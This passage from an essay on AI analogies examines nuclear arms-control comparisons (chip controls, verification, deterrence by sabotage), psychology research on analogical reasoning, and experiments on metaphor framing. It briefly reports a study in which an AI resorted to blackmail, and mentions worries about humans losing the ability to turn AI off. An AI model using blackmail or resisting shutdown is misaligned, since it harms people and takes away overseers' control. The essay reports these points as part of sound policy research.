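In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered to allow three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and inspectors could also spy. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests.

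Sometimes a better instrument solved such problems. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, use this case to show that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check independently. They say nobody has a comparable way to detect in advance what harm an AI system will do.

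This difference is critical for a treaty that limits what AI systems can do. It matters much less for a treaty that limits how much computing a country may use to train them, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity.

Chips aren't radioactive, so they are harder than uranium to detect at a border. Large data centers partly make up for this because they are easy to see, though that doesn't help detect a truckload of smuggled chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives the example of a 960-megawatt data center campus beside a nuclear power plant, and notes that both can be detected and monitored.

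Governments could also create a substitute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would move the vast majority of AI chips into monitored facilities. The number of sites doesn't have to be an obstacle, because the IAEA already monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities.

AI's many uses are a much bigger problem for verification than for controlling chips. An enrichment plant does only a few things, so inspectors learn little beyond what they came to check, but a data center may run a company's products, its secret research and a government's intelligence work on the same chips. Daley warns that better tools for detecting a forbidden training run are also better tools for spying, so improved monitoring can make a country less willing to accept it. Cryptography might let a country prove how it used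 its chips without revealing anything else, but Daley says it is still conjecture that this would work against a hostile state.

Copying a model doesn't interfere with a limit on training, but it would ruin an agreement to delete one. Inspectors could count the nearly 2,700 missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed under the 1987 treaty, but no inspector could establish that a country had deleted its last copy of a model.

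Private ownership again matters less than it seems to. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors already visit privately owned chemical plants.

The speed of AI development weakens the conclusion in another way. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause AI development while their computing power keeps growing. At the start, the country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. After two years, it would need less than six because it would have many more chips. Over time, each side therefore has less time to respond to cheating and needs more monitoring to deter it. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last almost 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement would never be worthwhile. Gan calls the assumptions behind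 these numbers illustrative, but the example shows how two countries could be able to verify an agreement and still be unable to sustain it.

### Deterring a rival

During much of the Cold War, each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack, so neither could expect to gain by attacking first. *Superintelligence Strategy* adapts this idea to AI as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A country wouldn't try to dominate the others by building a superintelligent AI, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

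Nuclear retaliation still works if it comes late. A submarine crew can strike back days after a surprise attack. But sabotage has to happen before the rival's project succeeds, so somebody has to notice in time. This difference seems critical, because the superpowers were deterred by retaliation that a surprise attack couldn't prevent.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests a substitute. It says the arrangement would be stable if each side could see enough of the other's work and could sabotage it, and that countries could improve both abilities. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that the deterrence would work only if the important decision-makers already believed in the threat, and that progress in chips and algorithms would probably make it temporary.

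In 1972 the superpowers agreed to limit missile defenses, because good defenses might have undermined deterrence. By the same reasoning, countries that rely on the threat of sabotage should agree not to protect their data centers too well. But they also need to protect those data centers from thieves who want to copy the models.

Copying also weakens the threat, because a country that keeps backups elsewhere would lose chips and time in an attack but not the model it had trained so far. AI's many uses could strengthen or weaken the threat. Attacking a data center that also serves banks and hospitals would do more damage, which makes the threat more frightening, but it would also be riskier, so the rival may not believe the threat. Private developers matter only if a government can't find out what its companies are doing or can't stop them.

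Attempts to sabotage nuclear programs are a closer comparison than mutual assured destruction. The Stuxnet computer worm, discovered in 2010, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, but Iran went on enriching uranium. This supports the claim that sabotage can delay a project, which is much weaker than the claim that the threat of sabotage would stop a country from starting one.

### Weakening the conclusion, dropping the analogy or learning from the difference

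The same three differences have quite different effects on the three conclusions:

| Difference | Scarce chips can limit who builds AI | Rivals can verify an agreement | Mutual vulnerability deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| many peaceful uses | makes control more costly | critical unless inspectors can avoid learning other secrets | could strengthen or weaken the threat |
| easily copied software | limits on training survive, limits on use don't | harmless for limits on training, fatal for promises to delete a model | weakens the threat, because backups survive |
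| private developers | mostly harmless | mostly harmless | harmless if governments can control their companies |

If only part of a conclusion depends on the missing feature, we can keep the rest. For example, "controlling chips can limit who has advanced AI" is too strong, but we can narrow it to "controlling chips can limit who trains the most advanced models, as long as few companies make the chips." The narrower claim relies only on what AI and nuclear weapons have in common.

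It is better to drop an analogy when the original outcome depended mostly on a feature that the new case lacks and has no good substitute for. Mutual assured destruction is an example. If deterrence in AI depends on whether countries can detect and sabotage each other's projects in time, we should study that directly, and the Cold War adds little. Daley keeps the nuclear comparison for verification but calls it "methodological, not strategic". Some nuclear agreements depended partly on both sides accepting that they were equally vulnerable, but a country that expects a permanent monopoly on advanced AI may have no reason to accept limits.

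A difference can also be the most useful thing we learn from a comparison. The neutron detector worked because warheads emit neutrons. AI capabilities give off nothing a detector could measure, so negotiators should look for something else to limit, such as the number of chips in a data center. This advice about treaty design would be sound even if nobody managed to negotiate a treaty.

### Finding out whether a difference is critical

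One way to find out how much a difference matters is to look at cases where it varies. Private companies make most of the chemicals relevant to chemical weapons, and countries still agreed to inspections. Biological weapons are less encouraging. The same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons, and the treaty banning biological weapons has no standing system of inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran an enormous secret program. This suggests that having many peaceful uses can be a critical difference, although Daley notes that ordinary politics also helped defeat the plans for inspections.

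Governments could also run new experiments, as Hume recommended. For example, two governments could have one team hide forbidden training runs among a data center's normal work while another team tries to find them. Suppose the second team finds 18 of 20 using only records of electricity and chip use, and analysts can't tell from the same records what else the data center was doing. Then AI's many uses would not be a critical difference for that kind of agreement. If the team finds only 6 that way and has to read the company's code to find the rest, AI's many uses would be a critical difference.

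Nuclear negotiators did something similar. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the system for verifying the 1996 nuclear test ban. In Gan's example, a pause in AI development would have collapsed more than 18 years before a group that took this long finished its work.

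## Whether people can tell relevant similarities from superficial ones

Working out which differences between AI and nuclear weapons are critical takes considerable knowledge of both. Most people who hear the comparison know much less, and they decide within seconds whether it sounds right. Anyone who gives analogies weight assumes that people can think of suitable comparisons and recognize bad ones. Psychologists have tested both abilities since about 1980 and found that people are fairly good at judging an analogy when someone explains the causes to them, but much worse at thinking of one.

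### How people match two cases

The psychologist Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory (1983) holds that people who understand an analogy match relations, meaning the ways things act on or depend on one another, and mostly ignore what the things themselves are like. Bach (2012), in *Analogical Cognition*, illustrates this with the sentences "Salmon eat minnows" and "Humans eat salmon". People match the salmon in the first sentence with the humans in the second because both do the eating, even though both sentences mention salmon.

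*Analogical Reasoning* (Gentner and Smith, 2012) compares carbon dioxide in the atmosphere to water in a bathtub. Emissions are the water running in, and removal is the water draining out. The water level falls only if more drains out than runs in, so the amount of carbon dioxide will fall only if removal exceeds emissions. People don't conclude that bubble bath would improve the atmosphere, because bubble bath has nothing to do with the water level.

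When people draw an analogy, they would rather carry over a fact that belongs to a system of matching relations, especially causal ones, than an isolated fact. Gentner calls this preference the systematicity principle. She also built it into a computer program that scores an analogy higher the more of these connected relations match.

The principle has good support as a description of how people think, but it is less reliable as a measure of an analogy's strength. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this objection with the earlier example of Antarctica and Mars, which it takes from a 1993 paper by McKay. Present-day Mars matches Antarctica in both its cold and the effects of that cold, so it scores higher than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago, even though the warmer Mars was a more likely place for life.

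People can easily make the same mistake about AI. Suppose someone argues that teams of AI agents will do serious harm because corporations do. A team with human supervisors who can refuse to go along is more like a corporation than an unsupervised team is. But corporations do harm even though their employees can refuse, so the analogy gives more reason to worry about the unsupervised team.

People can avoid this mistake when they know which causes help produce an outcome and which hinder it. Hee Seung Lee and Keith Holyoak found in 2008 that removing a hindering cause from the case being judged could make people more confident in their conclusion about it, even though this made the two cases less alike.

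Holyoak and the philosopher Paul Thagard had earlier added two influences to Gentner's account. In their multiconstraint theory, people also consider how similar the matched items seem in meaning and what the analogy is for. None of the three influences is a strict rule. Their program gives each possible pairing a starting strength based on meaning and purpose, then repeatedly adjusts the strengths until it settles on a set of pairings that fit together.

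When people use a bathtub as an analogy, their goals help to explain how they ignore most of what they know about bathtubs. In a 1996 experiment that Gentner and Smith describe, people who could match an analogy in two ways chose the match that was relevant to their goals. This is sensible when solving a problem, but it could lead someone trying to win an argument about AI to choose whichever match suits their side, though the experiment did not test that.

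### The fortress and the tumor

The best-known experiments on finding analogies use a puzzle about a doctor whose patient has an inoperable stomach tumor. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumor would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way to it, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumor from different directions, so they are strong only where they meet.

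In *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak began by having people read a story about a general attacking a fortress. Many roads lead to the fortress, but all are mined, and a large force would set off the mines. So the general divides the army into small groups and sends them down all the roads at once.

Only about 10% of people solve the tumor puzzle without the story, while about 30% solved it after reading the story. When the experimenters hinted that the story might help, the share rose to about 75% according to Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (1993), or about 90% according to Gentner and Smith. So among people who would otherwise have failed, the story helped only about 22% without a hint, but between about 72% and 89% with one. Bauernschmidt repeated the experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*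 and also found that people did significantly better with a hint.

Gick and Holyoak also recorded people thinking aloud. One participant, who had read a story in which the general learned of an unguarded road, concluded only that the doctor might need new information too. The similarity is real but much too vague to help treat a tumor.

In another version, the general's men dug a tunnel under the mines. Eight people who read it suggested operating on the patient, four of them only after a hint, even though the puzzle's terms make operating impossible. Some participants thought this restriction might apply only to removing the tumor, and most who suggested an operation considered it dubious. Still, the story led them to an answer that fitted the general's situation better than the doctor's.

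### What comes to mind and what seems sound

Gentner and her colleagues wanted to measure separately what reminds people of an earlier case and what they think makes a good match. They had 30 MIT students read 32 short stories. In one, a hunter shoots at a hawk and misses because his arrows have no feathers. The hawk gives him some of hers, and he promises never to shoot at a hawk again.

About a week later the students read new stories and wrote down any old ones that came to mind. Every new story contained events like those in an old one, but some also had similar characters, and in others the events also caused one another in the same way. The students then rated from 1 to 5 how well they could draw conclusions about one story from the other.

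| What the new story shared with the old one | Example | Old stories recalled | Average soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| events and characters | an eagle gives a hunter feathers in return for a promise, and he shoots her anyway | 78% | 2.8 |
| events and plot | a country offers its attacker computers, and the attacker promises peace | 44% | 4.4 |
| events only | a country sells its neighbor computers in return for a promise, and the neighbor attacks anyway | 25% | 2.7 |

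A story about an eagle reminded people of an earlier story about a hawk, but they didn't think the resemblance was worth much. A story about a country with computers reminded far fewer people of the hawk story, although people thought it was a much better match.

The instructions described superficial resemblances as a sign of a poor match, which may have led the students to give the expected answer. Gentner and her colleagues removed that description in a second experiment, and the results still supported their conclusion. Participants could also pick out the better match when they had several in front of them, so they had not simply forgotten the plots.

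These rates could have quite a large effect outside the laboratory, where superficial matches are often more common than deep ones. Suppose someone has ten cases in memory that share only events and characters with a new problem, and one that shares its plot. If each type of case came to mind as often as it did in the experiment, about 95% of the cases recalled would be superficial matches.

The favorable findings about people's judgment are also limited because the stories stated their causes. In a 1987 study by Stephen Reed, people rated how useful one mathematical problem would be for solving another. They sometimes rated a problem with a similar story above one with the same solution. Gentner and her colleagues suggest that these people may have lacked the knowledge to recognize the better match.

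### People who choose their own analogies

Some experiments test whether people can recall a story that a psychologist gave them a week earlier, a task that people rarely face in ordinary life. Kevin Dunbar watched scientists at work in microbiology laboratories and found that they constantly used analogies to form hypotheses, design experiments and make sense of unexpected results. The cases they drew on shared causes with the problem at hand, as good analogies should, but many also shared superficial features. For example, one scientist guessed that a new bacterium's genes would resemble those of a very similar species. The scientists' success therefore doesn't show that they could easily have found a useful case that looked quite different.

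Isabelle Blanchette and Dunbar provided stronger evidence in *How analogies are generated* (2000). Most of the analogies people came up with themselves for a political problem had little superficial similarity to it. But superficial similarity again strongly affected which cases people recalled from a set they had been given to remember.

Critics replied that the people producing analogies might have made them up on the spot, without recalling anything. In 2015 Máximo Trench and Ricardo Minervino addressed this objection by using popular films that participants had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. They asked participants to argue for a position in a situation with the same structure as one in a film. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70% used the film, compared with 30% when it didn't. Gentner's 2025 encyclopedia entry *Analogy* cites this result as support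 for the original conclusion that people seldom think of a deep analogy without a surface similarity to remind them.

Both sides make a valid point. Thirty percent is a respectable share for people who got no hint, and inventing an analogy can be as useful as remembering one. But superficial similarity still more than doubled the chance that people would use a case, even though it made the case no more relevant.

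### Irrelevant echoes of past wars

Superficial similarities can also affect decisions. In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich asked 42 political science students how to resolve an invented international crisis. Different versions contained details that recalled different wars but had no bearing on the decision, such as whether refugees fled in boxcars or in small boats. These details changed what the students recommended.

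Gilovich got a similar result from people with more experience. He asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate invented players, and they gave higher ratings when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional. Because the samples were small, the results are better evidence that such comparisons can affect judgment than of how large the effect usually is.

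In *When History Seems to Repeat Itself*, Ghilani, Luminet and Klein (2022) tested larger groups and used lessons about causes instead of stray details. Participants read that the Second World War resulted either from the harsh treatment of Germany at Versailles in 1919 or from the appeasement of Hitler at Munich in 1938. They then read that the United States was being either tough or conciliatory toward Iran, and predicted what Iran would do with its nuclear program. Their predictions were scored from −100 to 100, with higher scores meaning more hope that Iran would use the program peacefully.

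When Ghilani and colleagues tested 132 students, mostly Belgian, the lessons had the expected effects. After the Versailles lesson, students who read about a tough American policy scored about 20 points lower than those who read about a conciliatory one. After the Munich lesson, those who read about the tough policy scored about 4 points higher. But when the study was repeated with 392 people in Britain, a tough policy lowered the score by 6 or 7 points whichever lesson people had read.

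The average effect across all four of their studies was 0.08 standard deviations. If we picked one person whose lesson matched the current policy and one whose lesson didn't, the first would have about a 52% chance of being more pessimistic. Among people who knew relatively little about the current situation, the effect was 0.24 standard deviations, which raises the chance to about 57%.

Historical analogies had a clearer effect on approval of leaders in *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024), which reports three experiments with 4,444 Americans. People were 7.4 percentage points more favorable to a president's choice of strategy when the president justified it with a historical analogy than when there was no analogy. But other reasoned justifications worked just as well, so analogies seem to have no special power to persuade.

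People can also mistake what they inferred from an analogy for something they were told. In experiments that Gentner and Smith describe, Blanchette and Dunbar had people read about an issue such as legalizing marijuana, and then about a comparable event such as the end of Prohibition. In a later memory test, participants often thought they had read statements about marijuana that they had only inferred from the comparison. People who make this mistake have no reason to check the analogy.

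### What this suggests about AI arguments

None of these experiments was about AI, so applying them to AI is an inference. People probably think first of things that resemble AI on the surface. Chatbots write like people, so it is natural to compare them to a child, a coworker, or a talking robot in a film. Someone who has never seen a model in training is less likely to think of selective breeding or salespeople on commission, although both have more in common with how training works.

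In a public debate, however, the speaker usually supplies the analogy. The audience only has to judge it, which people did well in the experiment with the hawk. But those students had read what caused the events in both stories. An audience that hears AI compared to a chimpanzee may not know why chimpanzees become dangerous or how developers train a model. It is probably closer to Reed's participants, who sometimes preferred the problem with the familiar story.

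Expertise should help, but only with the part of the comparison the expert knows. A machine learning researcher can see that gradient descent adjusts a network directly, but may have a poor idea of what made nuclear treaties work. A historian of arms control may have the opposite problem.

Someone who finds an analogy with the right kind of structure can still be biased. People arguing for a position, as in the film experiment, look for cases that support it. Comparisons of AI with dragons and with Microsoft are both about how power develops over time, but each side chose the one that suited its conclusion.

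### Aids that help

The simplest aid is to tell people that something they already know may be relevant. In the tumor experiments, this hint made people much more likely to use what they knew. For analogies about AI, a more specific hint would probably work better, such as asking what else learns by repeating whatever earned a reward.

More evidence supports comparing two cases side by side. In one experiment, people saw a picture of a truck towing a car and another of a car towing a boat. When the experimenter pointed to the car in the first picture and asked what went with it in the second, people often chose the other car. If they had first rated how similar the pictures were, they were more likely to choose the boat, which was also being towed.

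Comparing cases also helps people find analogies. Gick and Holyoak showed in 1983 that people who had compared two stories with the same solution were more likely to apply it to a new problem. *Reviving inert knowledge* (Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2009) found that working out what two cases have in common can also help people recall earlier events with the same structure. Naming the common pattern seems to help people remember it.

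People also relied more on superficial matches when they had to answer quickly, and they made more such errors in the picture task when they had to count backward at the same time. Someone who hears an analogy during a fast argument about AI may judge it better afterward.

Most of this research had people compare cases that share a structure, but people arguing about AI more often have two analogies with opposite conclusions. Comparison may help there too, because it also highlights differences between parts that play the same role in each case. A pet chimpanzee and a golden retriever both grow up among people, so comparing them draws attention to the generations of breeding behind the retriever. Someone can then ask whether AI training has a counterpart to that breeding.

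Comparing two analogies for the same conclusion is riskier. Someone who compares salespeople chasing bonuses with students cramming for an exam will quickly see that rewarding a measurable result can produce something nobody wanted. The pattern will be clearer and easier to remember, so it may seem more convincing, but the comparison adds no evidence that AI training works the same way.

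## Whether metaphors for AI change what people believe and support

Critics such as Barnett worry that a vivid comparison can change people's minds about AI without giving them a reason to. Researchers can test for this effect by giving two groups the same facts, described with different metaphors, and comparing the conclusions they reach. Most experiments of this kind have been about politics, and the best-known ones are about crime.

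### Crime as a beast or a virus

In *Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011), 485 students read a short report about rising crime in an invented city. Half read a version that called crime a wild beast preying on the city, and half read one with the same crime figures that called it a virus infecting the city. Of those who read the beast version, 74% proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56% of those who read the virus version. The rest mostly proposed social reforms, such as better schools. The students seemed unaware of the metaphor's influence, since nearly all said the statistics had affected them most and only 3% said the metaphor had.

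In an online version, a single word, "beast" or "virus", produced almost the same difference. But when people gave a synonym for one of the words and then read a report without the metaphor, the word made no difference. So the effect seems to depend on applying the word to crime.

In another version, people chose what to investigate before giving advice. When the metaphor opened the report, 40% of the beast group chose the police or prisons, compared with 22% of the virus group. When it came at the end, the groups did not clearly differ, at 31% and 36%. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor works by affecting how people interpret what they read next.

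*When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) found no such effect in four experiments, the largest with 1,026 people. The experiments added a version that simply called crime a "problem", and participants ranked five policies instead of proposing their own. In two of the experiments, participants ranked the policies both before and after reading, and their rankings shifted toward enforcement whichever word they had read. However, the first ranking was about major cities in general and the second was about the city in the report, so the change of question may explain some of this shift.

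Thibodeau and Boroditsky's reply, *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), focused on one of the five policies, neighborhood watch programs. People had rated these as closer to enforcement in 2011 but closer to reform in 2014, and Steen and colleagues had counted them as enforcement. Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted them as reform and combined data from Steen and colleagues' largest experiment with data from a new one of their own. With this classification, 34% of the beast group and 30% of the virus group chose enforcement. With the old one, the virus group had chosen enforcement more often. There was a good reason for the change, but a result that reverses when one answer is reclassified is weak evidence.

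Their stronger evidence comes from another experiment, in which 521 people chose between more street patrols and school reform. Those options leave little room for argument about how to categorize the answers.

| Experiment | Beast: chose enforcement | Virus: chose enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| 2011, several metaphorical phrases, people propose solutions | 74% | 56% |
| 2011, one word, people propose solutions | 71% | 54% |
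| 2014, one word, first choice of five policies, old classification | 53% | 55% |
| 2015, one word, choice of two policies | 61% | 53% |

The effect is probably real but much smaller than it first appeared. In 2011 Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported that the metaphors made a bigger difference than whether someone was a Democrat or a Republican. But in the two-policy experiment, Democrats and Republicans differed by 22 percentage points, while changing the metaphor made a difference of only about 8.

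*Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013) and the 2015 reply both found that the metaphor influenced even people who couldn't remember it. This supports the critics' worry even if the effect is small, because people can hardly correct for a metaphor they don't remember.

### The average effect in politics

*Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) combined 91 experiments with a total of 34,783 participants. On average, a metaphorical message moved people 0.11 standard deviations further in the direction it implied than a non-metaphorical one. If one reader of each kind of message were picked at random, the reader of the metaphorical one would be further in that direction about 53% of the time. The average excludes the 2011 crime experiments because they had no version without a metaphor.

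Metaphorical words, such as "battle" for a political dispute, had an average effect of only 0.04, compared with 0.22 for messages built around a metaphorical idea, whether or not they used such words. For example, a news story can treat an election as a race by reporting who is ahead in the polls. But that story also contains different facts from one about the candidates' policies. The larger effect may therefore come partly from the facts, in which case it is not evidence that metaphors persuade people without giving them reasons.

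Even these averages may be a little too high. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, and the average was 0.13 in journal articles but 0.05 elsewhere. A standard correction for missing studies, however, left the overall average unchanged. Metaphors may also be stronger in real politics. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), a review of earlier research, found that the metaphors scholars study in political texts are typically more negative and extreme than those used in experiments.

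### Human-like language about AI

The most detailed AI experiment is about wording that makes AI sound human. Critics say phrases such as "the model thinks" lead people to overestimate AI. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this claim on Americans with no background in computer science, and analyzed the answers of 815 who had passed a reading test.

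Each person answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of articles, and then answered more questions. Some read about language models and others about recommendation systems, which suggest things to watch or buy. Each set of articles came in two versions with the same substance but different wording. For example, one version of the language model articles said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other replaced this with "the mechanisms behind them".

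The researchers measured 13 outcomes, including who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it, and whether it will replace doctors and teachers. They used Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses, so the results could support the hypothesis of no effect. An ordinary significance test can only reject that hypothesis or fail to reject it.

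With both technologies combined, the results favored no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes. They were inconclusive on the other, whether AI will be as good as human teachers. The separate results were less tidy:

| Articles about | Favored no effect | Inconclusive | Favored an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| both technologies combined | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| language models | 7 | 5 | 1 (weakly) |
| recommendation systems | 10 | 3 | 0 |

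This is good evidence against a large immediate effect, but not against a small one. The combined comparison had about 360 people on each side. An ordinary comparison of two groups that size would detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, roughly the average effect for political metaphors, only about a quarter of the time. Asking people questions before and after reading may improve those odds somewhat. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that small effects could still matter, or could build up over years of exposure.

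According to Hou and colleagues, an earlier study by Nanna Inie and three co-authors (2024) similarly found that human-like descriptions of AI products did not, overall, affect people's trust in them.

### The text about AI's dangers

Another 97 of the 815 people read articles about the dangers of AI. Afterward they thought AI's effect on society was worse (very strong evidence, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000), and they had less confidence in safety testing. So a single reading session can change opinions about AI, which makes the lack of an effect from human-like wording more informative.

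The change in confidence is harder to interpret, because the questions about testing were different before and after. The questions about losing control of AI also changed. For example, people were first asked whether AI can influence people's opinions, and later whether humans might become unable to turn it off. Agreement fell in all five groups, probably because the later claims were stronger. But on a five-step scale, it fell by only 0.14 points among people who had read about dangers, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 in the other groups. The before-and-after test was inconclusive, but the comparison between groups suggests that the articles about dangers made people more worried about losing control.

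None of this shows how an analogy affects people's views. The main experiment varied verbs and grammar, and "the model thinks" is a much weaker comparison than "AI is like a chimpanzee." The articles about dangers did compare the power of AI to that of nuclear weapons, but they also described Hinton's warnings and an experiment in which an AI resorted to blackmail. These gave readers new information about AI, including some good reasons to worry. A 2025 experiment by Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen found that articles about AI's benefits or risks could influence Americans' opinions of it, but those articles also differed in content.

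### "Pandora's box" and "arms race"

A few experiments come closer to testing an analogy for AI. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues described AI to a national sample of Americans as either a Pandora's box or social progress. People who read about progress were more supportive of AI. Pictures of menacing movie robots made no difference by themselves, but they changed the effect of the text. Because "social progress" is a favorable claim and not an analogy, the difference in support could come from praising AI rather than from comparing it to Pandora's box.

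"Arms race" is the comparison with the most obvious political importance. A 2019 survey, GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, told some Americans that their country should stay ahead of China in AI. It told others that an AI arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, quoting either Elon Musk or the physicist Stephen Hawking. Only the Musk version had a clear effect, lowering support for investment in military AI by 27%. The Hawking version gave the same warning about war, so it is odd that it had so little effect. Perhaps the quotations differed in a way that mattered, or one of the results was a fluke.

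The survey can't measure the effect of the phrase "arms race", because everyone read it, including the people who got no further message. To test the phrase, the researchers would have had to tell some people only that both countries were investing billions of dollars in AI for military uses.

Surveys such as *From tools to thieves* (2025) collect the metaphors people choose for AI, but those choices may result from people's opinions rather than cause them.

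### How analogies enter policy

A metaphor that hardly changes public opinion could still matter if it influences a few officials. Maas's *AI is Like…* describes how analogies can affect what engineers build, what scholars study, which problems get political attention, which solutions officials consider, and how legislators and courts treat a technology.

His catalogue of AI analogies lists the issues each one emphasizes. If AI is a product, it seems natural to apply product safety law, which does little about dangers that arise during development. If AI is like nuclear weapons, rivalry between states and the spread of the technology seem more important. If it is like electricity, officials may think more about its uses across the economy and who benefits. These are conclusions officials might draw if they took an analogy seriously, but the catalogue is not evidence that anyone has done so.

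In one of Maas's historical cases, the US military treated "cyberspace" for over a decade as another domain of war, like land, sea, air and space. Maas says this expanded the military's role in computer security and supported the creation of US Cyber Command. A new command is consistent with the comparison, because armed forces often have a separate command for each domain. But in 2008 malicious software got into classified military networks, and the Pentagon ordered the new command the following year. The breach might have prompted that order whatever word the Pentagon used for the internet.

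A striking label can also fail to persuade people. According to Maas, campaigns to ban blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines gained support by emphasizing the terrible injuries these weapons cause, but a similar approach has worked less well against "killer robots".

With AI policy, it is even harder to tell whether a metaphor influenced a decision or was only rhetoric. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* notes that the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan begins by describing a "race to achieve global dominance". Officials who already wanted to promote the American AI industry could have chosen that opening after deciding on the policy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the story of a race with China has distorted policy, and quotes a policy researcher who says that in Washington, "attach the word China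 to anything and you can get it done". It adds that some people promoting the story want government contracts or looser regulation. If so, lobbying may explain both the story and the policy.

The public does not seem to agree with opponents of regulation that the race with China is a reason to avoid stricter rules. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a poll of 2,702 registered voters, most of whom preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead as a result. But the poll had no comparison group, so it can't rule out that mentioning China lowered support for regulation.

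To show that an analogy influenced a policy, a historian would need evidence that officials considered or rejected an option because of it. Early drafts and minutes might show this, especially if the analogy appeared before the decision and a different analogy led another agency to a different policy. Judges' use of analogies is easier to trace because they publish their reasons.

### A test that separates the analogy from the information

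An experiment can show that an analogy changes beliefs beyond the information it carries only if it includes a group that gets the same information without the analogy. AI studies have often lacked such a group. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes surveys of 7,867 American adults, some of whom read that AI can "amplify" bias in society. The researchers compared the people who read each message with a group that had read nothing. If the message about amplifying made people more worried, that might be because they learned that AI can be biased. A better comparison group would read that AI can make existing biases worse, with no mention of amplifying.

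The same approach would work for nuclear weapons. Everyone would read the same basic facts about AI and then say how strongly they support international inspections of data centers.

| Group | What the text adds to the basic facts |
|---|---|
| facts only | nothing |
| reasons | AI could do enormous harm, few companies make the chips, and inspectors could count them |
| reasons and nuclear analogy | the same reasons, and AI is like nuclear weapons |
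| reasons and rival analogy | the same reasons, and AI is like electricity |

The important comparison is between the group that got only the reasons and the group that also got the nuclear analogy. If both groups support inspections equally, the analogy added nothing. If the nuclear group supports them more, the analogy may have helped people understand the reasons, which a few comprehension questions could check. The electricity group would show whether any familiar analogy would have the same effect.

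Readers may also take the comparison as a sign that an expert finds AI extremely dangerous, and an expert's opinion is some evidence. The researchers could prevent this inference by telling readers that a coin toss had decided which comparison the text would use. If the nuclear analogy still increased support among people who knew this and understood the reasons equally well, the critics would have a strong case.

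The crime experiments suggest some further precautions. Researchers should decide how to classify answers before they see the data, and test the policy wording on people at about the same time. They should put the analogy at the start of the text for some readers and at the end for others, and ask everyone again a few weeks later.

To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, they would also need about 1,600 people in each group, or about 6,300 across all four. The FrameWorks Institute surveyed more people than that. If the true effect were 0.04, the average for metaphorical words in politics, each group would need nearly 10,000.

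## What the history of science shows about analogy as evidence

Experiments on metaphors can show whether an analogy changes people's minds, but not whether the resulting conclusions are true. The history of science is more useful for that because scientists have often been able to check what they inferred. For each case, we can ask what feature scientists projected by analogy, what connected it to the known similarities, and how they tested the inference.

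| Analogy | Projected feature | Connection in the source | What tested it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gravity and electricity | force falls with the square of distance | a mathematical proof | measurements of electric force | right |
| laboratory electricity and lightning | pointed metal attracts it | regular association | an iron rod in a thunderstorm | right |
| breeding and nature | selection changes living things | inherited differences and unequal reproduction | many facts about species, later studies of wild animals | right |
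| sound and atomic spectra | frequencies are multiples of a basic one | the way strings and tuning forks vibrate | measurements of more spectral lines | wrong |
| sound and light | a medium carries the waves | sound needs something to vibrate | failed attempts to detect the medium, then relativity | wrong |

### Electricity and lightning

In the 1760s the chemist Joseph Priestley suggested that electric force falls with the square of the distance, as gravity does. His evidence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, was that a hollow charged shell has no electrical influence on anything inside it. Newton had proved the same about the gravity of a hollow shell.

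This happens because of how area and force change with distance. For someone inside the shell, one small patch of it might be nearby and another, in the opposite direction, twice as far away. If both fill the same narrow cone of view, the far patch has four times the area. Under an inverse-square law, each bit of the far patch pulls a quarter as hard, so their pulls cancel. If the force fell with the cube of the distance, each bit would pull an eighth as hard, and the near patch would pull twice as hard as the far one.

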